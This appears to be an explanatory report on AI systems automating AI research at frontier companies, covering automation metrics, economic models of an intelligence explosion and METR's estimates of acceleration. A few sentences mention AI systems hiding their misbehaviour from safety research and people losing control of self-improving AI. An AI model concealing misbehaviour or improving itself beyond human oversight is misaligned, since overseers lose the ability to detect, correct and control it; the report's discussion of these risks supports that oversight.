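# Protecting human safety when AI automates AI research

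## What it means for AI to automate AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work in AI research and development (R&D) that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. It happens mainly at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes the Gemini models through its Google DeepMind laboratory. All three use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Some think it could set off an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

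Experts disagree about how much of this is new. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials and academics. According to the paper, some observers see the start of a feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheet replacing paper. The participants broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now, but disagreed about how likely they are. Part of the dispute is about what AI research consists of and which parts a machine can take over.

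### The steps of the work

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to write the code, assemble the data, run a small experiment and read the results. If the results support the idea, the team uses it in a full training run, which can last three months or more. Anthropic's chief science officer describes two stages in this run (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining produces a raw model of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches that model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. After the run, the team evaluates the model and decides what to try next.

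People have handed over coding to AI more completely than any other step of AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code at Google in early 2026. OpenAI instead counts the time worked by agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). None of these numbers measures the value of the code, and Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure.

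AI systems can also run experiments well once a person has set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This task is narrow, and speed is easy to measure. On a broader range of requests from researchers at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

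The evidence is thinner for large training runs. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote that AI systems might help with monitoring and troubleshooting, but that data on how well they do so was limited. OpenAI has since recorded a notable increase in its agents' work on monitoring runs. Anthropic describes a case in which an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude isolated the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

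AI systems already do much of the evaluation in AI research. Toner and colleagues describe how companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which once required human judgement. Some of the evidence on automation also relies on AI grading. For example, when Anthropic reports how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, a Claude model has classified which sessions count as successes.

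It is harder to say how far AI has automated coming up with ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

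Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement in the middle of a project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the test can measure progress between models but cannot show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

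People still make almost all the decisions about what to work on. At OpenAI, people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals.

It is debatable how much that protects against runaway progress. If choosing the right problem matters most in research, an AI system without that skill is little more than a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This seems right about much of the engineering, but the supervision experiment is a reason not to apply it too broadly. The agents did extremely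 well by the score that people had set, but that score proved an imperfect guide to what works in large models.

### Assisting, leading and full automation

A claim that AI "does" some share of research is hard to interpret without knowing what the person working with it still does. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, proposed a scale for this in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, named after the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The paper lists over sixty tasks in six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and rates each from 0 to 5.

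| Level | Name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
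| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

An engineer who pastes an error message into a chatbot and tries its suggestions is getting assistance. The engineer with the crashing training jobs handed over the whole problem and got back a tested fix, which fits the description of "leads". At level 5, no person would have needed to notice the crash.

Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The share that Claude led was below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)), and 1% in March, according to a Reuters story (KSL's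 *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*), so nearly all of the increase came within about half a year.

The 26% figure should be treated with some caution because it is Claude's estimate of its own part in the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". It adds that future systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not cover that progress. Research in which AI leads a quarter of the work also need not go a quarter faster.

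### Why this work comes early, and out of sight

AI research may well be automated before most other work, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. This research is mostly digital, so an agent can change a program, run it and observe the result without waiting for a laboratory or a factory. Much of it has clear measures of success, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model improves through feedback on which of its attempts worked. A company that automates its AI research gains an edge over its rivals. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own workflows, and Toner and colleagues add that the companies' researchers know from experience which tasks suit a model.

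The order in which AI is taking over research tasks was not very surprising. In 2024 Epoch AI held open-ended interviews with eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). Their forecasts differed greatly, but all eight expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues warn that automation could speed up capability research more than the safety research meant to keep it in check, because safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a system may hide its misbehaviour.

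Outsiders can see little of this because it depends on internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Reuters reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company's risk report from that month describes an internal model that is more capable than Mythos 5, its frontier model at the time, and that Anthropic has no plans to release (AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026)). Someone who studies only the products on sale therefore misses the strongest systems and the work they do.

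Outsiders who do get access to a company's internal data cannot always report what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier (Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

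### From Good's argument to company targets

The idea that AI could automate AI research is about as old as the field. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". For decades there was no engineering programme behind the argument. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, treated it as a practical danger. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, they proposed a red line against AI systems copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out.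 By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The system OpenAI describes for that date would work under human supervision, though people often take the date as a target for full automation. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its interim goal was an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has met that goal by its own measurements. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away". Anthropic's timeline puts the closing of the loop at "20XX?". In their September paper, Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will be able to do months-long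 research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

The companies still treat the 2024 red line as relevant. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that, given the uncertainty about alignment (how far an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This wording does not rule out self-improvement that people oversee, so much depends on what counts as oversight when agents do most of the work.

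### The policy question

The question for governments is how to protect people from the possible harms of faster research while keeping the benefits of frontier work. Those benefits could include economic growth and new cures, so the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns against taking any decision to slow AI progress lightly. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety. Chan, Winter and colleagues, however, fear that AI capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever holds the strongest systems could escape the usual checks on power.

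For now the companies make most decisions. The Associated Press reported that President Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Legislators in California and New York have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and the European Commission has published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR and Epoch AI supply measurements from outside the companies, and groups such as the Institute for Progress and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the researchers cited here work, use them to write policy proposals. In July 2026 about 1,337 of the companies' employees, by the count of Anthropic's Jack Clark, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, or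 deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

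## How automated research could speed up AI progress

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts with the supply of research labour. A frontier AI company employs thousands of researchers at most, and people take years to train. If an AI system can do the same work, the company can run as many copies as its computing hardware (compute) allows. Those copies look for ways to make the next system run on less compute or do better research. When they succeed, the same chips supply more research labour, which goes into building the system after that.

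Other technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip design tools. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues argue that AI could differ because AI systems would do a growing share of the work to produce their successors, so each advance would speed up a larger part of the process. They focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Most of the modelling therefore holds compute fixed to estimate how far software progress alone could go.

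### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a company's existing hardware could replace. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5×10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. The division is then simple:

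10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5×10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2×10^7 researchers

That is 20 million people. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The central estimate of 20 million researchers is the labour OpenAI's current hardware would supply if an AI system reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, which cannot yet do everything an expert does. If the system needed ten times as many tokens for the same work, the estimate would fall to 2 million. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its capacity for running models on this work, leaving none for customers. Still, even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, far more than any AI company employs.

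This workforce could also grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains some of this drop, but a substantial part comes from software.

### The condition for acceleration

More researchers do not guarantee faster and faster progress, because ideas also get harder to find. Economists often describe the balance with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

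dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, such as how much work a system does per unit of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the amount of effective research labour. λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If β is 1 and the research staff stays fixed, A gains the same amount every month, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

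While people do the research, better software does not automatically produce more researchers. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

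The paper's worked case uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The case starts from recent estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. Nine doublings take about 17 months.

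Now suppose that λ is 0.9 and β is 1.0. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the one before.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.39) | λ = 0.9, β = 1.0 (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 7.8 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 54 months |
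| Growth rate afterwards | about 11 times the starting rate | about half the starting rate |

Software quality rises about 500-fold in both columns, so progress can continue even when r is below 1. There could also be a burst of progress in that case. Both columns start from today's pace, but a company's pace might jump when its research staff first grows from thousands to millions, which the columns leave out. The value of r only determines whether the pace rises or falls after that.

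The 17-month figure assumes that r stays at 1.39 throughout that 500-fold improvement and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the starting pace. A doubling every 4.5 months is slightly more than a sixfold gain each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that include both threefold and tenfold yearly gains. If the starting pace were threefold and r were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

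The step from A to E is also uncertain. If better software makes each system smarter instead of allowing more copies to run, someone has to decide how many extra researchers a smarter system is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Diminishing returns

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, if the model and data are right) is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other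 two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Papers on language do not include all the work that improved language models. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also lacked a detailed record of software quality over time, so they had to assume that it improved at a steady rate. These problems could make their estimate of r too high or too low.

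A second method uses OpenAI's own resources after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input, inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. The true figure may be higher, because this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's own inputs. Together, the two methods make an r above 1 plausible but don't establish it. It seems best to treat the 17-month case as an illustration of what would happen if r were 1.39.

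### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. The worked case leaves out this limit. Ho and Whitfill illustrate its possible effect with a standard formula in which extra labour still helps when compute is fixed, but less than it otherwise would. If compute has a two-thirds weight in the formula, r falls to a third of its value. Their central estimates of r would then be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop would fade.

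The size of this correction depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measured how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek shifted from staff towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Labour can largely stand in for compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

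Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on what they counted. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds almost nothing without extra experiments. The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

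How much automated research speeds up AI progress depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve those predictions. However, Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test.

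Compute could limit how much automated research speeds up AI progress, but that limit could still be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one case in which labour and compute are complements, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. At that rate, a year's progress would take less than two weeks.

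Compute also complicates the estimates of r. All of them come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, and some software improvements work well only at scale. The Transformer, for instance, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little. An analyst who credits all of that gain to software will overestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias estimates of r upward.

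Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve. Automated researchers could then keep discovering better algorithms that the company lacks the compute to use.

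They also give a reason the past may mislead in the other direction. Researchers have had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs, because they could expect more compute every year. A company with a fixed stock of compute could tell its AI systems to look for such algorithms, though no one yet knows how many exist. The dependence on growing compute still looks like the most serious weakness in the published argument, since it affects both the estimate of r and what happens after automation.

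### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies partly avoid these problems by using reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts instead of human examples.

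That method suits much of AI research but suits biology less well, because feedback there often has to come from slow and costly laboratory work. A shortage of data may therefore affect where progress accelerates more than whether it does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, not the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

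### Tasks that resist automation

The equation E = kA applies only if AI does all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part can hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company in which AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never quite all. With the values Tadepalli uses, a company whose AI systems can do half the tasks could raise its research output only about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. If they can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

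Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the output it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the work still left to humans limits progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. The simpler equation hides this distinction because it treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

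In this model, each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates of r are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from the ranges of uncertainty. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

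Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training cannot stop the loop in the model. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of the overall chance of an intelligence explosion. The more useful finding is that measuring the rate of efficiency progress more accurately would resolve almost half of the model's uncertainty.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a related conclusion for a network of research fields that help one another. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and the model reaches a singularity, where its quantities become infinite, within six years. That simulation also assumes that higher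 output pays for more research, so it is not a forecast for software alone. Much depends on how fast AI must take over tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back the rest.

Partial automation could also speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's potential. AI might improve that code very quickly, but at most by a factor of two. After that, progress would depend on other parts of the system, where AI might help less.

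### Slow processes and parallel work

Some research steps, such as full training runs, take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. The equation for A treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a new model before using it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

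Ord shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so growth stays finite however large each step is. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

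Few researchers expect infinite progress, but the same point also casts doubt on the 17-month case, in which the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If every new generation needed a three-month training run, each would have to deliver roughly six doublings, a 64-fold gain, to keep that pace. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep shortening them. There is no direct evidence of how much either method can reduce the wait.

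Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while generation times fall, continue at a high but steady rate once they reach their minimum, and finally level off. This pattern would still not be safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would, as Ord points out, fit a decade of progress into each year.

Adding researchers can also speed up progress only so much, because some work has to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they have to try changes, see the results and try again. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) objects that the standard equation ignores this limit and lets a large enough research staff achieve any speed, even when λ is low. Extra copies of the same AI system may also add less because they tend to think alike. Trammell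 remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Tools that divide work among many agents and combine the results, such as Anthropic's agent teams, can raise the limit on how many researchers a project can use at once. If these tools improve as fast as the automated workforce grows, the condition r > 1 still determines whether an explosion happens. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find out when extra agents stop helping. No one has yet done this at scale, so an r above 1, though necessary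 for an explosion on fixed inputs, may not be enough.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Most of these calculations describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research, but Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

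The test multiplies three numbers, and their product has to exceed 1. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for model ability. The third is how many points a model gains from more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

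For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower still.

This puts the loop below the threshold, but 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. The threshold may also have moved. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than algorithmic efficiency, the first number falls below 1 and the threshold rises above 15% per point. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are likely approaching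 the threshold. Testing that conclusion requires measuring how much each new model speeds up research, and many of the available figures are employees' own estimates.

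## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The most detailed public estimate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the doubling, but very little of the evidence for the 80%.

The doubling is an acceleration factor, meaning the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. It is easy to confuse with how much faster researchers feel they are working or how much more code they write, both of which are usually much larger.

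### Feeling faster and being faster

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools for each task. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, AI had slowed them down by 19%.

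That slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that the same kind of trial no longer gave a reliable estimate. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

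People may still overestimate the gain. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Part of the difference may be that people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth their time. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's trial found that tools from that period slowed participants down. The survey and the trial covered different people and work, so both could be right, but the comparison is a reason to discount self-reports.

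Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which in May had criticised the staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, treated the polls as very loose evidence.

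### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate measure of coding speed would say little by itself about research speed. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code, and the other four choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.4 hours of coding plus four hours of everything else:

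8 hours ÷ (0.4 + 4) hours ≈ 1.8

The researcher therefore does about 1.8 times as much research. Coding now fills only 9% of the working day, so making it another ten times faster would raise the total to just under 2 times, as would eliminating coding time entirely.

This example assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of coding and other work. Anthropic's figures do not fit that assumption. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With a fixed mix, they could have done this only if they had previously spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. Either much of the new code adds little, or people now use code in place of other work, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking about which one to run.

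Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure implies a substantial gain. If each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, a researcher's effective output more than doubles in all the standard economic models that Kwa considers. For example, if research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. However, the conclusion depends heavily on how useful the extra lines are, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it.

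OpenAI's September account of its own research mostly measures activity too. By mid-August, its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was above $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute also grew significantly over that time. Researchers were asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding support sessions for people whose experiments had failed.

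OpenAI says that many of its staff have the impression that these tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It gives no overall acceleration factor, and it expects progress to grow more slowly than these counts because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, as in the coding example. An agent does not necessarily contribute as much in three days as a person does, so OpenAI's figures are compatible with either a large or a modest acceleration.

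### Scoring the models

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of how researchers spend their time. The two common ways to do this both become less reliable as models get better.

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. By April 2026 it had reached roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them.

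METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to deal with this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions whose results may take months to become clear, such as which research direction to pursue.

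*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as a figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as one from inside Google. Some of this gap may come from converting benchmark scores into hours. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

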